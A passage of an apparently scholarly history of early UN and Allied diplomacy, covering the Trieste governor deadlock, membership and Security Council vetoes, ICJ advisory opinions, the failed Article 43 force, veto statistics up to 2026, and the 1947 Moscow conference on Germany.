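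The search went badly from the beginning. The UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1949) contains the British account, which Cadogan had given the previous summer. He raised the matter with Gromyko in January 1947, and Gromyko said he had no instructions. In February the Western delegates gave Gromyko five names, and he had no comment on them. Between April and June he proposed three candidates, and the others rejected all three. The American and British delegates each said they could accept several of the proposed names, but Gromyko would accept only his own candidates.

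In June Gromyko told the UN Security Council that it would be wasting its time unless the four powers had agreed beforehand. He was right, although he was doing more than anyone else to prevent an agreement. In October the permanent members asked Italy and Yugoslavia to agree on a candidate, but they also failed. Gromyko then said he could accept one other candidate, but the remaining members could not agree on that person.

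By January 1948 the British delegate was the one without instructions. In March the Soviet delegate proposed eight candidates for governor, and the British delegate called them unacceptable. On 20 March, Britain, France and the United States proposed returning the whole Free Territory to Italy. They argued that Yugoslavia had practically absorbed its zone, so no governor could do his job. Yakov Malik, who had replaced Gromyko, later called the proposal a manoeuvre to influence the Italian election. Italians voted four weeks after the proposal, so he was probably at least partly right. He also complained that the Western commanders had signed agreements in March that gave Italy control of their zone's finances. Each half of the Free Territory was growing closer to the neighbour that claimed it.

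In February 1949 Malik announced that the Soviet Union would accept Colonel Flückiger, a Swiss candidate whom Britain had suggested in September 1947. The British delegate, Sir Terence Shone, replied that his government was no longer prepared to consider any governor. By then Stalin had broken with Tito, so the Soviet Union had little reason left to protect the Yugoslav zone, and appointing a governor would have begun the period within which British and American troops had to withdraw.

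The UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1949) records the 10 May vote on Flückiger, in which the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted for him and the other nine members abstained. He needed seven votes, so he failed without any permanent member having to use its veto.

The appointment was still on the agenda of the UN Security Council in late 1953. On 5 October 1954 Britain, the United States, Italy and Yugoslavia settled the matter outside the Council, in a memorandum they signed in London. Italy took over the Western zone, including the city, and Yugoslavia kept its own zone and gained a small strip of the Western one. The Soviet Union took note of the arrangement and did not contest it. Italy and Yugoslavia confirmed the border in a 1975 treaty.

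### Admission to the United Nations

The treaties allowed the Allies to support the former enemies' applications for UN membership but did not oblige them to. According to the preamble of the *Treaty of Peace with Italy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1950), peace would make it possible for the Allies to support an Italian application. The other four treaties had similar preambles.

Under Article 4 of the Charter, membership was "open to all other peace-loving States" that accepted the Charter's obligations and were able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council had to recommend an applicant before the General Assembly could admit it, and any permanent member could veto the recommendation.

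On 1 October 1947 the Security Council voted on admitting all five countries to the UN. Italy and Finland each received nine votes, but the Soviet Union vetoed both. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria did not get the required seven votes, so the Western powers did not need a veto to keep them out. The Soviet Union had no objection to Finland itself, and said it would vote for Finland and Italy if the Western powers let in the other three. The Western powers refused, accusing those three governments of suppressing their opponents.

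The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a government could lawfully attach such a condition to its vote. In its *Advisory Opinion of 28 May 1948* (1948), the court answered no, by nine votes to six. The judges reasoned that Article 4 contained a complete list of five conditions, which would lose its meaning if members could add their own: an applicant had to be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. Another country's admission had no bearing on whether the applicant met these conditions, so members had to consider each application on its merits.

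The opinion had little effect, partly because of limits the judges themselves had acknowledged. They called the five conditions "very wide and very elastic", and allowed a government to consider any political factor it could connect with them in good faith. They also said that the reasons in a member's mind were "subject to no control", so the ruling covered only what a government said about its vote. A delegate could still withhold a vote for Finland as a bargaining tool without saying so. The six dissenters included the British and French judges as well as the Soviet one, so the Court had not split along Cold War lines.

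In November 1949 the General Assembly tried to get around the veto by asking the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could admit a state that the Security Council had not recommended (*Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members*, 1949). The Court said no the following March, by twelve votes to two.

The deadlock lasted until December 1955, when the Assembly asked the Security Council to consider eighteen applicants together. The Nationalist government on Taiwan, which still held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia. The Soviet Union then vetoed the non-Communist applicants. The next day it proposed admitting all the applicants except Mongolia and Japan, and on 14 December those sixteen joined, including the five former enemies. In substance this was the kind of bargain the Court had ruled out in 1948, since each side accepted the other's candidates to get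 its own admitted.

Libya was among the sixteen. In 1949 the Assembly had decided that Libya would become independent and called for its admission to the UN once it did. The Soviet Union vetoed Libya's application in 1952, and the Assembly could not admit it over the veto.

### The missing commissioners

The peace treaties required Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to guarantee freedom of expression, worship, political opinion and public meeting. In early 1949 a Hungarian court sentenced Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the country's Catholic Church, to life in prison, and Bulgaria imprisoned a group of Protestant pastors. The United States, Britain and several of their allies accused the three governments of breaking the treaties, but all three rejected the charges.

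Under the treaties, if direct talks failed, the dispute went to the American, British and Soviet heads of mission in the country's capital, who had two months to resolve it. If they did not, either party could send it to a commission of "one representative of each party and a third member selected by mutual agreement". The third member had to come from a neutral country. If the parties could not agree on him within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose him. The commission decided the dispute by majority vote.

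This design gave nobody a veto over the result, which looks good, but the drafters had not planned for a government that refused to name its own representative. The Soviet Union would not let its heads of mission take part, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania then refused to appoint anyone.

The General Assembly took the matter to the International Court of Justice in October 1949. On 30 March 1950 the judges found, by eleven votes to three, that disputes existed and that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had to appoint their representatives (*Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (First Phase)*, 1950). The Assembly had allowed the three governments thirty days to comply, and none did.

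The judges then had to decide whether the Secretary-General could appoint the neutral member anyway, so that a commission of two, one from the accusing side and one neutral, could hear the case. In the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 18 July 1950 (second phase)* (1950), they decided by eleven votes to two that he could not. His power came only from the parties' agreement, which covered cases in which they could not agree on a third member, but not the "much more serious case" in which one party refused to cooperate at all. A commission of two could also decide only if both members agreed, whereas the treaties called for a majority of three.

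The judges admitted that the literal wording did not completely exclude appointing the third member first, and that the three governments were breaking a treaty obligation. But they held that their duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

This is legally defensible, but it let a government avoid judgment on one broken promise by breaking another. The judges thought the danger to similar clauses elsewhere was small, since each party normally wants its own representative on a commission. That is true of a government that hopes to win or at least soften the result, but one that expects to lose does better if the commission never meets. The drafters could have closed the gap with one more sentence allowing the Secretary-General to fill any empty seat, and the judges noted that a few other treaties did provide for a party's refusal to appoint a representative. The Trieste statute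 had almost the same clause, with the same gap.

In November 1950 the General Assembly condemned the three governments for their refusal. No commission ever met.

### How much did the procedure matter?

In these four cases, the ministers seem to have succeeded where they had arranged for somebody else to decide and failed where they had not, but the stakes also differed. Control of Eastern Europe did not depend on the outcome in Libya, whereas an honest inquiry into political trials in Hungary might have threatened the government there.

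Libya is the fairest test, because the same four powers dealt with the same territory under two procedures. Until September 1948 they needed unanimity, and they agreed on nothing. Fourteen months after they lost their vetoes, the General Assembly reached a decision. The delay may have helped, since it gave the Libyans time to organise and made a return to Italian rule harder to defend. But the four governments were no closer to agreement, so the change of procedure was probably the main reason for the decision.

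It also helped that the governments with troops in Libya found the result acceptable. Britain had wanted to administer Cyrenaica for ten years and did not get to, but it had good relations with Libya's new king, who let it keep military bases under a 1953 treaty. Britain might have been less willing to keep its promise if the Assembly had given Tripolitania to the Soviet Union.

In Trieste, the voting rule mattered in 1947 but hardly at all in 1949. Without a veto, the Western powers could probably have found seven votes for a governor in the spring of 1947. He would then have had to take charge of a zone held by Yugoslav troops, and Yugoslavia might not have let him. In 1949 Flückiger had only two votes, too few to be appointed under any reasonable voting rule.

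Without the veto, Italy and Finland would have joined the UN eight years earlier. But Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had too few votes to get in on their own, and were admitted in 1955 largely because the Soviet Union could keep other countries out. Waiting did little harm to either side, since an applicant without a seat could still trade, sign treaties and join alliances. Italy, for example, became a founding member of NATO in 1949.

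Better drafting would have achieved least in the human rights disputes. One more sentence in the treaties would have allowed a commission to meet, and it would quite likely have ruled against all three governments. But they had already ignored the Court's ruling that they must appoint their representatives, and with the Soviet army still in two of the three countries, they would probably have ignored the commission too.

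## The Security Council at work: first vetoes and an army never formed

The Security Council first met in London on 17 January 1946, when work on the peace treaties had barely begun. Its early business resembled the foreign ministers', since most of it concerned troops still abroad after the war. Iran complained about Soviet troops on 19 January. Two days later the Soviet Union complained about British troops in Greece, and Ukraine about British troops in Indonesia. Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on 4 February.

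The General Assembly had elected Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland to the six temporary seats, and the Soviet Union could rely only on Poland. A proposal needed seven votes, so the Western powers could usually defeat one by withholding their support. For example, Ukraine proposed sending a commission to Indonesia. Only the Soviet Union, Mexico and Poland were in favour, according to *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations' yearbook, and Britain refused to take part in any commission. The proposal failed without a veto. The Soviet Union had too few supporters to block proposals this way, so it often used its veto.

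### Iran and the Soviet walkout

Soviet and British troops had entered Iran in 1941 to secure a supply route, and a treaty required them to leave by 2 March 1946. In January, Iran told the Security Council that Soviet officers were supporting an autonomy movement in the northern province of Azerbaijan and had turned back Iranian soldiers on their way there. The Soviet delegate denied interference and said neighbours should settle such matters between themselves. On 30 January the Council unanimously asked Iran and the Soviet Union to report on their negotiations.

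The deadline passed with Soviet troops still in Iran, and on 18 March Iran complained again. Gromyko argued that the troops were already leaving, so nothing threatened the peace and the complaint did not belong on the agenda. He lost by nine votes to two. On 27 March he asked for a delay until 10 April, again won only two votes, and walked out.

He could not use his veto here, because it did not apply to procedural matters such as the agenda, and a party to a dispute had to abstain on proposals for settling it peacefully. Walking out was therefore the strongest protest he had left.

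The other members carried on without him. They asked both governments whether the withdrawal depended on concessions from Iran. The Iranian ambassador had already told them that in Moscow the Soviets had demanded an indefinite stay for some troops, autonomy for Azerbaijan and a joint oil company. The Soviet government replied that its troops would be out within a month and a half, and that the other matters had nothing to do with it. On 4 April the Council adopted an American resolution "relying upon" this assurance and put off the question until 6 May, which gave the Soviet Union a public deadline based on its own promise.

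The two governments announced an agreement the same day, and on 15 April Iran withdrew its complaint. Gromyko, who had returned to his seat, wanted the Council to drop the matter. Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, thought the withdrawal might have automatically removed the complaint from the agenda. The Council kept it on the agenda anyway, and Gromyko refused to take further part in the discussions, according to a United Nations summary of the case. On 8 May, ten members voted in his absence to ask Iran to report by 20 May on the withdrawal of Soviet troops (UN Security Council 1946).

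Soviet troops left Iran that month. The Council probably helped by making a broken promise embarrassing, but Iran had also offered a joint oil company in return. The April agreement made the company subject to approval by the Iranian parliament, which rejected it in October 1947, long after the troops had gone.

### The first veto

France had governed Syria and Lebanon between the wars, and both French and British troops were still there. In December 1945 France and Britain had agreed to withdraw them, but on conditions that Syria and Lebanon considered a breach of their sovereignty. The French delegate told the Security Council that his government did not mean to stay indefinitely. The British delegate said he sympathised with the wish to see the troops go.

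Britain and France denied that this was a "dispute", which would have obliged them to abstain. Egypt wanted the Council to treat the existence of a dispute as a procedural question. Otherwise, its delegate argued, a permanent member could veto the finding that it was in a dispute and so keep its vote in its own case. The Soviet delegate disagreed, even though his view would have helped Britain and France on this occasion. The Council avoided deciding the question, and Britain and France abstained voluntarily, without admitting that there was a dispute.

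The American draft stated the Council's confidence that the troops would leave "as soon as practicable" and that the parties would negotiate without delay. On 16 February seven members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland voted against. The Soviet vote was the first veto. Vyshinsky, the Soviet representative, sided with the complainants and thought the text too weak.

Britain and France said they would act on the majority's wishes anyway. Their troops left Syria in April 1946 and Lebanon by the end of the year.

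### Spain

In April 1946 Poland asked the Security Council to have every UN member break off relations with Spain, where General Franco had come to power with German and Italian help. The Council appointed a subcommittee, which found that Franco's government was not yet a threat to the peace but could become one. The subcommittee proposed that the General Assembly recommend breaking off relations if Franco stayed in power.

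On 18 June nine members voted for the subcommittee's plan, the Netherlands abstained and Gromyko vetoed it. He thought the finding was too mild and that the Security Council should act itself instead of handing the matter to the Assembly.

Eight days later the Council voted on an Australian and British draft that would have kept Spain on its list of current business. Nine members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland voted against. The Mexican president of the Council declared the draft adopted on the grounds that the matter was procedural. Gromyko replied that the preamble contained conclusions about Spain, which made the matter substantive.

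The president put his ruling to a vote. Eight members supported it, the Soviet Union and France opposed it, and Poland abstained. Because two permanent members had voted against the ruling, he concluded that both it and the draft had been defeated. This was the first double veto. France had voted for the draft but then supported the rule that let Gromyko defeat it, presumably because France had endorsed the sponsors' statement at San Francisco.

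The veto achieved little. According to the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1946*, the Council unanimously adopted another resolution on Spain the same day, and this one kept the question on its list. In November the Council unanimously removed it, which left the Assembly free to act. In December, six months after the veto, the Assembly recommended that members recall their ambassadors from Madrid, a weaker measure than the subcommittee's plan, which Gromyko had vetoed for being too weak.

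### The Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain blamed Albania and took the case to the Security Council.

The Council first voted on a subcommittee to examine the evidence. The British delegate asked whether he could vote, since his country was a party to the dispute. The president said he could, because appointing a subcommittee did not fall under the chapter on peaceful settlement. The Soviet delegate considered it an investigation, and therefore subject to a veto, but he did not oppose it or press the point.

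On 25 March 1947 Britain asked the Council to find that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Seven members voted for this, Syria abstained, and the Soviet Union and Poland voted against. Gromyko said there was no proof.

Two weeks later the Council recommended that the two countries take the case to the International Court of Justice, and this time the Soviet Union abstained. The Court was better placed than the Council to make the finding of fact that the veto had blocked, and in 1949 it held Albania responsible and ordered it to pay damages. It also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

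### The Greek frontier

The quarrel over northern Greece did the most to turn the Western governments against the veto. In August 1946, while the Greek government was fighting a civil war against Communist guerrillas, Ukraine accused it of provoking incidents on the Albanian border. The United States proposed a commission to investigate the whole frontier. Eight members voted in favour, but the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal on 20 September.

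Greece then accused Albania, Bulgaria and Yugoslavia of supporting the guerrillas. On 19 December the Council unanimously set up much the same commission. The Soviet Union may have thought it could influence an inquiry better from inside, or it may not have wanted to block two commissions in a row, a week after the foreign ministers had finished their treaties.

In 1947 most of the commissioners concluded that all three neighbours had helped the guerrillas, Yugoslavia most of all. The Soviet and Polish members blamed the Greek government. The United States proposed a new commission to watch the frontier and help settle disputes there. Nine Council members voted for the proposal, but the Soviet Union vetoed it on 29 July. On 19 August the Soviet Union vetoed two more drafts, one Australian and one American, which also had nine votes each.

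The United States then tried to hand the problem to the General Assembly. Under the Charter, the Assembly could not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council was dealing with it, unless the Council asked. On 15 September the Americans proposed that the Council ask. Gromyko, who was presiding that month, ruled that the members must first decide whether the proposal was procedural, and they overruled him by eight votes to two. The proposal then won nine votes, but he declared it defeated by his own veto. When the Americans insisted that it was procedural, eight members agreed with them, and Gromyko vetoed that decision as well.

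It made no difference, because the members dropped Greece from the Council's list, a step that the United Nations record of voting practice shows they had always treated as procedural. In October the Assembly sent its own committee to the frontier. The Soviet Union and Poland refused their seats on it, and Greece's three northern neighbours would not let its observers in, so the observers worked from the Greek side for four years.

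The double veto was used for only a short time after this. In May 1948 the Soviet Union used it to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The French president of the Council accepted that the first veto was valid. Four elected members challenged him, arguing that they had never agreed to the San Francisco statement, but they won only six of the seven votes they needed.

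In September 1950 Nationalist China also tried a double veto, to keep a representative of Communist China out of a debate on Taiwan. Nine members considered the invitation procedural and China did not. The British president ruled that it was procedural, and when he asked who wished to overrule him, nobody voted to do so. The Chinese delegate called this arbitrary and illegal. A president with most of the members behind him could therefore ignore a double veto. No permanent member has used one since 1959.

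### How abstention stopped counting as a veto

Article 27 required the "concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this meant that all five had to vote in favour, so an abstention by any of them would defeat a proposal just as a vote against would.

Gromyko was the first to test this. When the Council voted on the subcommittee for Spain on 29 April 1946, he disliked the proposal but did not want to defeat it, so he abstained, and the Council treated it as adopted. Other permanent members soon did the same, and all five accepted the practice. The United Nations record lists 64 decisions between 1946 and 1954 that seem to have been substantive and passed with at least one permanent member abstaining.

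When the Council recommended Israel for UN membership in March 1949 while Britain abstained, a few elected members objected that the Council could not create principles that changed the Charter. The Charter's text supported them, but the permanent members kept the practice of not treating an abstention as a veto because it suited them. A government could let a proposal through without having to defend it at home or to its allies, and it could still block a proposal by voting no. In 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted that abstention did not block a decision.

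Absence was a harder case, because an absent member has not chosen to let a resolution pass. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Council because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat after losing the civil war. North Korea invaded South Korea in June. With the Soviet Union absent, the Council recommended that UN members help the South, and in July it asked those sending troops to put them under American command.

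The Soviet Union called these decisions illegal because two permanent members had been absent: itself and what it considered the legitimate government of China. The resolution of 27 June had passed with exactly the seven votes it needed, but one was Nationalist China's, so the Soviet Union counted only six. The other governments replied that absence was the same as abstention, and that a member could not stop the Council's work by staying away.

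The Soviet reading of the text was defensible, but the boycott was a blunder. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and vetoed an American draft resolution on Korea on 6 September. The Soviet government never tried a long boycott again.

### An army on paper

The veto was meant to protect the permanent members because they would do the fighting. Under Article 43 of the Charter, every UN member was to sign an agreement promising the Security Council troops, facilities and rights of passage. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would advise the Council and direct the forces. The committee first met in London on 3 February 1946, and the Council's first veto came later that month.

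The officers had to agree on general principles before anyone could negotiate the agreements themselves. On 30 April 1947 they delivered a report of 41 articles. The five delegations all accepted 25 of them but disagreed about the other 16.

The five permanent members agreed that they should supply most of the force at first, but disagreed on how to divide the burden. The Soviet Union wanted each of them to contribute forces of the same strength and mix of land, sea and air units, unless the Council allowed an exception. The others wanted contributions of comparable overall value, so that one country could send more ships and another more infantry.

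Suppose one member can spare ten warships and another only one. Under the Soviet rule, each sends one, and the UN has a weak fleet of two. Under the Western rule, the first sends ten and the second makes up the difference in soldiers. The UN then has a far stronger fleet, but most of it belongs to one government. In 1947 that would have been the American government, so the Soviet Union had good reason to distrust such a force.

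In June the delegations gave the Council provisional estimates of the size the force should be:

| | United States | France | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army divisions | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8–12 |
| Aircraft | 3,800 | 1,275 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The Americans wanted more than three times as many aircraft as the Soviets did, but the Soviet and British figures were very close. Size alone would probably not have prevented an agreement.

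The powers disagreed more about where to station the troops. The Soviet Union wanted each country to keep its contingent within its own borders until the Council called for it, except for troops occupying former enemy states. The others wanted to allow contingents at any foreign base their governments had a right to use. They also wanted members to provide the UN with bases. The Soviet delegates pointed out that Article 43 mentioned facilities and rights of passage but not bases.

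The Soviet Union also wanted contingents to go home between 30 and 90 days after finishing their task, unless the Council decided otherwise. The others preferred "as soon as possible". With a fixed deadline, one veto could end an operation by blocking an extension, whereas without a deadline, one veto could keep troops in place by blocking a decision that they should leave. The officers had seen this problem in Iran and the Levant, and knew which default suited them.

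Both sides had a military case. The Western officers were right that troops who start from home arrive late. But the United States and Britain had bases around much of the world, while the Soviet Union had few outside its own region, so a rule that favoured foreign bases gave the Western powers an advantage.

The Council debated the report that summer without resolving the main differences, and in 1948 the Committee reported that it could get no further. No country ever signed an Article 43 agreement, so the Committee, which still meets regularly, has no army to direct.

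The veto did not cause this failure, since no majority could have made the Soviet Union sign an agreement about its own troops, but it made the force less useful. The Council could never have used it against a permanent member or a state under a permanent member's protection, so governments had little reason to accept foreign bases or unequal contributions to create it. When the Council supported a war in Korea, the United States supplied the commander and most of the foreign troops. For each later peacekeeping mission, the UN borrowed soldiers from willing governments.

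### Going to the Assembly instead

The General Assembly had no veto, but it normally met only in the autumn and could only make recommendations. In November 1947, after the Greek vetoes, the Americans persuaded it to create an Interim Committee, known as the Little Assembly, which would meet between sessions and in which every UN member would have a seat. It could study disputes and, within limits, investigate them. The Soviet Union and its allies boycotted it, saying it usurped the Security Council's role.

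The Interim Committee's main work on the veto was a long list of the Council's possible decisions. Drawing on the committee's report, the Assembly recommended in April 1949 that the Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural. It also asked the permanent members to agree on when they would refrain from using the veto. They met that October and reported that they could not agree, because the Soviet Union had not changed its position. All five did accept that they should consult one another before important decisions. The Interim Committee fell out of use during the 1950s.

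Once the Soviet delegate had returned during the Korean War, the Americans could no longer count on the Council. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted a stronger measure, *Uniting for Peace*, by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions. If disagreement among the permanent members kept the Council from dealing with a threat to peace or an act of aggression, the Assembly would take it up at once. It could recommend collective measures, including armed force in cases of aggression or a breach of the peace. Any seven Council members could call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours, and no veto applied. The Assembly also invited governments to keep troops ready for the UN, as a substitute for the Article 43 force, but few made firm offers.

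Two crises in the autumn of 1956 showed how much the UN's ability to end an intervention depended on which power was intervening. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the fighting in Egypt, where they were about to intervene alongside Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Council sent the question to the General Assembly, which called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. British and French troops had left by Christmas. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly took up that question too and called on the Soviet Union to withdraw, but the Soviet army stayed.

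The procedure was the same in both cases, but the United States was ready to put heavy financial pressure on Britain and not ready to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary. An Assembly vote could give a willing power support and some legitimacy, but it could not make up for the lack of one.

The UN's handling of Russia's invasion of Ukraine followed the Hungarian pattern. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on 25 February 2022, and two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection. On 2 March the Assembly demanded a withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, but Russia continued the war.

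### The record to late 2026

The Soviet Union voted against 43 of the 44 proposals that permanent members blocked between 1946 and 1949, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). The exception was a Soviet proposal of August 1947 for a commission to supervise a ceasefire in Indonesia, which France vetoed while the Dutch were fighting to keep their colony. Half of the 44 were applications for UN membership, often repeat applications.

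The pattern changed as former colonies joined the UN and the West lost its safe majority. The United States cast its first veto on 17 March 1970, and over the next two decades it used the veto far more than the Soviet Union did. Britain and France last used theirs on 23 December 1989, over the American invasion of Panama, according to the UN's list in the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*.

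SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) gives totals up to 7 April 2026. With the two vetoed drafts of that autumn added, the figures at the end of October were:

| Permanent member | All vetoes | On UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| Britain | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
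| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 323 vetoes on 267 proposals, since several members sometimes vetoed the same one. Some lists have slightly higher totals because they count votes on single paragraphs or on candidates for Secretary-General.

Recent vetoes concern a few wars. Between 2000 and September 2025, vetoes defeated 58 draft resolutions and three amendments (Sievers and Daws, 2025, *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*). Eighteen of the drafts were about Syria, and Russia vetoed all of them. Nineteen were about the rest of the Middle East, chiefly Israel and the Palestinians, and the United States vetoed seventeen of those.

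On 26 April 2022, two months after the veto on Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a rule requiring it to debate any veto within ten working days. The Assembly can't reverse the veto, but the government that cast it can explain itself in front of every UN member. Evatt would have recognised the idea, since it adds discussion without taking any power away.

The rule has not made vetoes rarer. Vetoes blocked 41 drafts and amendments in the about 22 years before the rule and 20 in the first three and a half years after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain most of the increase, and the rule may have prevented other vetoes. But a debate is unlikely to deter a government that has already decided to vote alone against fourteen others, as the United States did over Gaza in June and September 2025.

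On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 to 2, with Somalia and Pakistan abstaining (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The General Assembly debated the veto ten working days later, on 1 October (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

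The sanctions themselves stayed in force because the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had made their return the default. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025. But the experts' mandate needed a new resolution, so Russia and China could end it by voting no.

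The same problem ended a peacekeeping mission in October 2026. The UN had kept observers in Western Sahara since 1991 to prepare a vote on the territory's future, which never took place. On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have supported Moroccan sovereignty and closed the mission the following April. Russia then proposed a one-year extension, which got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. It needed nine votes in favour, the number now required on a Council of fifteen. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that the mandate would expire the next day. The mission ended sooner than either country had proposed.

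### Paralysed, or still in one room?

Critics of the veto usually say that it has paralysed the Security Council whenever action mattered most. Hungary, Afghanistan and Ukraine are good evidence of this, as are the vetoes that protected allies at war. Defenders usually reply that without the veto the great powers would not have joined the UN, or would have left.

The charge against the veto is weaker for armed force than for measures that need no army. Without a Soviet veto in 1956, the Council might have voted to defend Hungary, but no government was willing to send an army. But a veto can block sanctions that UN members would have to obey, and the General Assembly can only recommend sanctions. A veto can also end inspections that are already under way.

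The evidence for the reply is mixed too. Japan had a veto in the League and left anyway. The Soviet Union walked out of the Security Council twice, in 1946 and 1950, both times over matters where its veto could not get it what it wanted, which suggests that being outvoted did tempt it to leave. But it came back both times. It learned from the Korean War that it could not veto anything while absent, so the veto gave the great powers a reason to attend as well as to join.

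No permanent member has ever left the UN, probably in part because each can veto force and sanctions. It seems less likely that they also needed a veto over investigations to stay. The Soviet Union remained a member even though it lost the argument over Iran's complaint and put up with the Assembly's observers on the Greek frontier for four years, both of which it denounced.

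## Germany, Austria and the failed conferences of 1947

In 1947 the Council of Foreign Ministers turned to treaties for Germany and Austria, where all four of its active members had troops. The American, British, French and Soviet ministers held 60 formal meetings that year, first in Moscow and then in London. Their deputies and a commission on Austria held another 209, according to the State Department's *Introduction* to its records of the talks. The ministers did not finish either treaty.

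### Four zones become three

At Potsdam the Big Three had agreed to treat Germany as a single economic unit, but they had also given each commander supreme authority in his own zone. Decisions for the whole country needed the agreement of all four commanders, who met in Berlin as the Allied Control Council. France, which had not been at Potsdam, blocked the central German departments that the Potsdam agreement called for.

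In 1945, failure to agree on Germany would have meant four poor zones under four armies. By 1947 the consequences of failure looked different, because Britain and the United States had merged the economies of their zones on 1 January so that surplus goods in one could go to the other. The merged area included the Ruhr, Europe's greatest concentration of coal and heavy industry.

George Marshall, the US Army's wartime chief of staff, replaced Byrnes as Secretary of State that January. In a radio report that NBC (1947) later printed, he said France and the Soviet Union were still welcome to join the merger. Soviet officials called the merger a breach of Potsdam and a first step towards dismembering Germany. They were right that it would lead to division, but Marshall could fairly answer that some unity was better than none. He complained that the Soviet authorities ran their own zone with almost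 no regard for the others and would not disclose how much food it had or what they were removing as reparations.

Neither side needed a treaty to carry on as it was, but delay cost the Western powers more because the United States and Britain were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to support occupation zones that could not pay for their own food.

### What the deputies had prepared

The deputies for Germany met in London in January and February 1947. They collected the views of the smaller allies in a book of more than 250 pages, but could not agree on how much those allies should take part in writing the treaty. The Western deputies wanted the smaller allies on the committees that would study the treaty, and the Soviet deputy did not.

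On 22 February the deputies asked a drafting committee to set out each delegation's position in a single document. The Soviet member stopped attending a day later. Murphy (1947), in *The United States Deputy for Germany at the Council of Foreign Ministers*, thought this was because the document would have shown the other three delegations in near agreement and the Soviet Union alone. Stalin had made much the same complaint about the London session of 1945. The deputies eventually sent the ministers separate proposals.

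### Six weeks in Moscow

On his way to Moscow, Marshall asked Bidault how long the session would last. Bidault replied that the more progress they made, the longer it would take, according to the Marshall Foundation's *The Negotiations in Moscow will be Extremely Difficult* (2023). The session opened on 10 March and lasted more than six weeks, despite making little progress.

*Political and Legal Organizations* (1947) lists the six items on the agenda: the Control Council's report on Germany, a provisional German government, the procedure for the peace treaty, the American draft pact on German disarmament, coal, and Austria. On the first day the ministers agreed to abolish the state of Prussia, one of the few things they agreed on. Two days later Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist Communism, a policy that became known as the Truman Doctrine.

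The main positions were as follows:

| Question | United States and Britain | France | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic unity | Share supplies between the zones and make Germany self-supporting | Secure German coal for France | Settle unity and reparations together |
| Reparations from current production | Not at the expense of the powers that were feeding Germany | Coal deliveries come first | 10 billion dollars, partly from current production |
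| German government | A central government with limited powers | An even weaker one | A stronger one |
| The Ruhr | The same control as the rest of Germany | Special control | Control by all four powers |
| German assets in Austria | Exclude property taken by force or duress | The same | Do not consider duress |

### Who would pay the reparations?

Reparations caused the most trouble. A victor can take a defeated country's machines, or leave them in place and take part of what they produce each year. The Soviet Union wanted the second method, called reparations from current production, because its own factories and towns were in ruins.

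Suppose that Germany can export goods worth 100 and needs to import food worth 100. If it sends goods worth 30 to the Soviet Union as reparations, it earns only 70 to spend on food. Somebody else has to pay for the rest or Germans go hungry, and in the western zones American and British taxpayers paid. When Bevin visited Stalin on 24 March, he said he did not mind reparations as long as Germany paid for them and not Britain. Stalin answered that the Soviet Union was not asking for much, at most a tenth of what Germany had spent on the war (*Record of a conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and E. Bevin*, 1947).

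Each government thought an earlier agreement supported its position on reparations. At Yalta, Roosevelt had accepted 20 billion dollars in reparations, half of it for the Soviet Union, as a basis for discussion. Marshall said that Truman had replaced this at Potsdam with reparations in factories and equipment. The Potsdam text does not expressly forbid taking reparations from current production, but it says that German exports should first pay for necessary imports, so the Western powers had the stronger argument on that point.

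The Allies had planned to remove many German factories, but now thought some of them should stay. The Americans did offer to study a limited amount of reparations from current production to make up for the factories that stayed, provided that this did not add to the occupying powers' costs. Marshall said the Soviet government never responded. The offer was vague, and its condition might have reduced the payments to very little for years.

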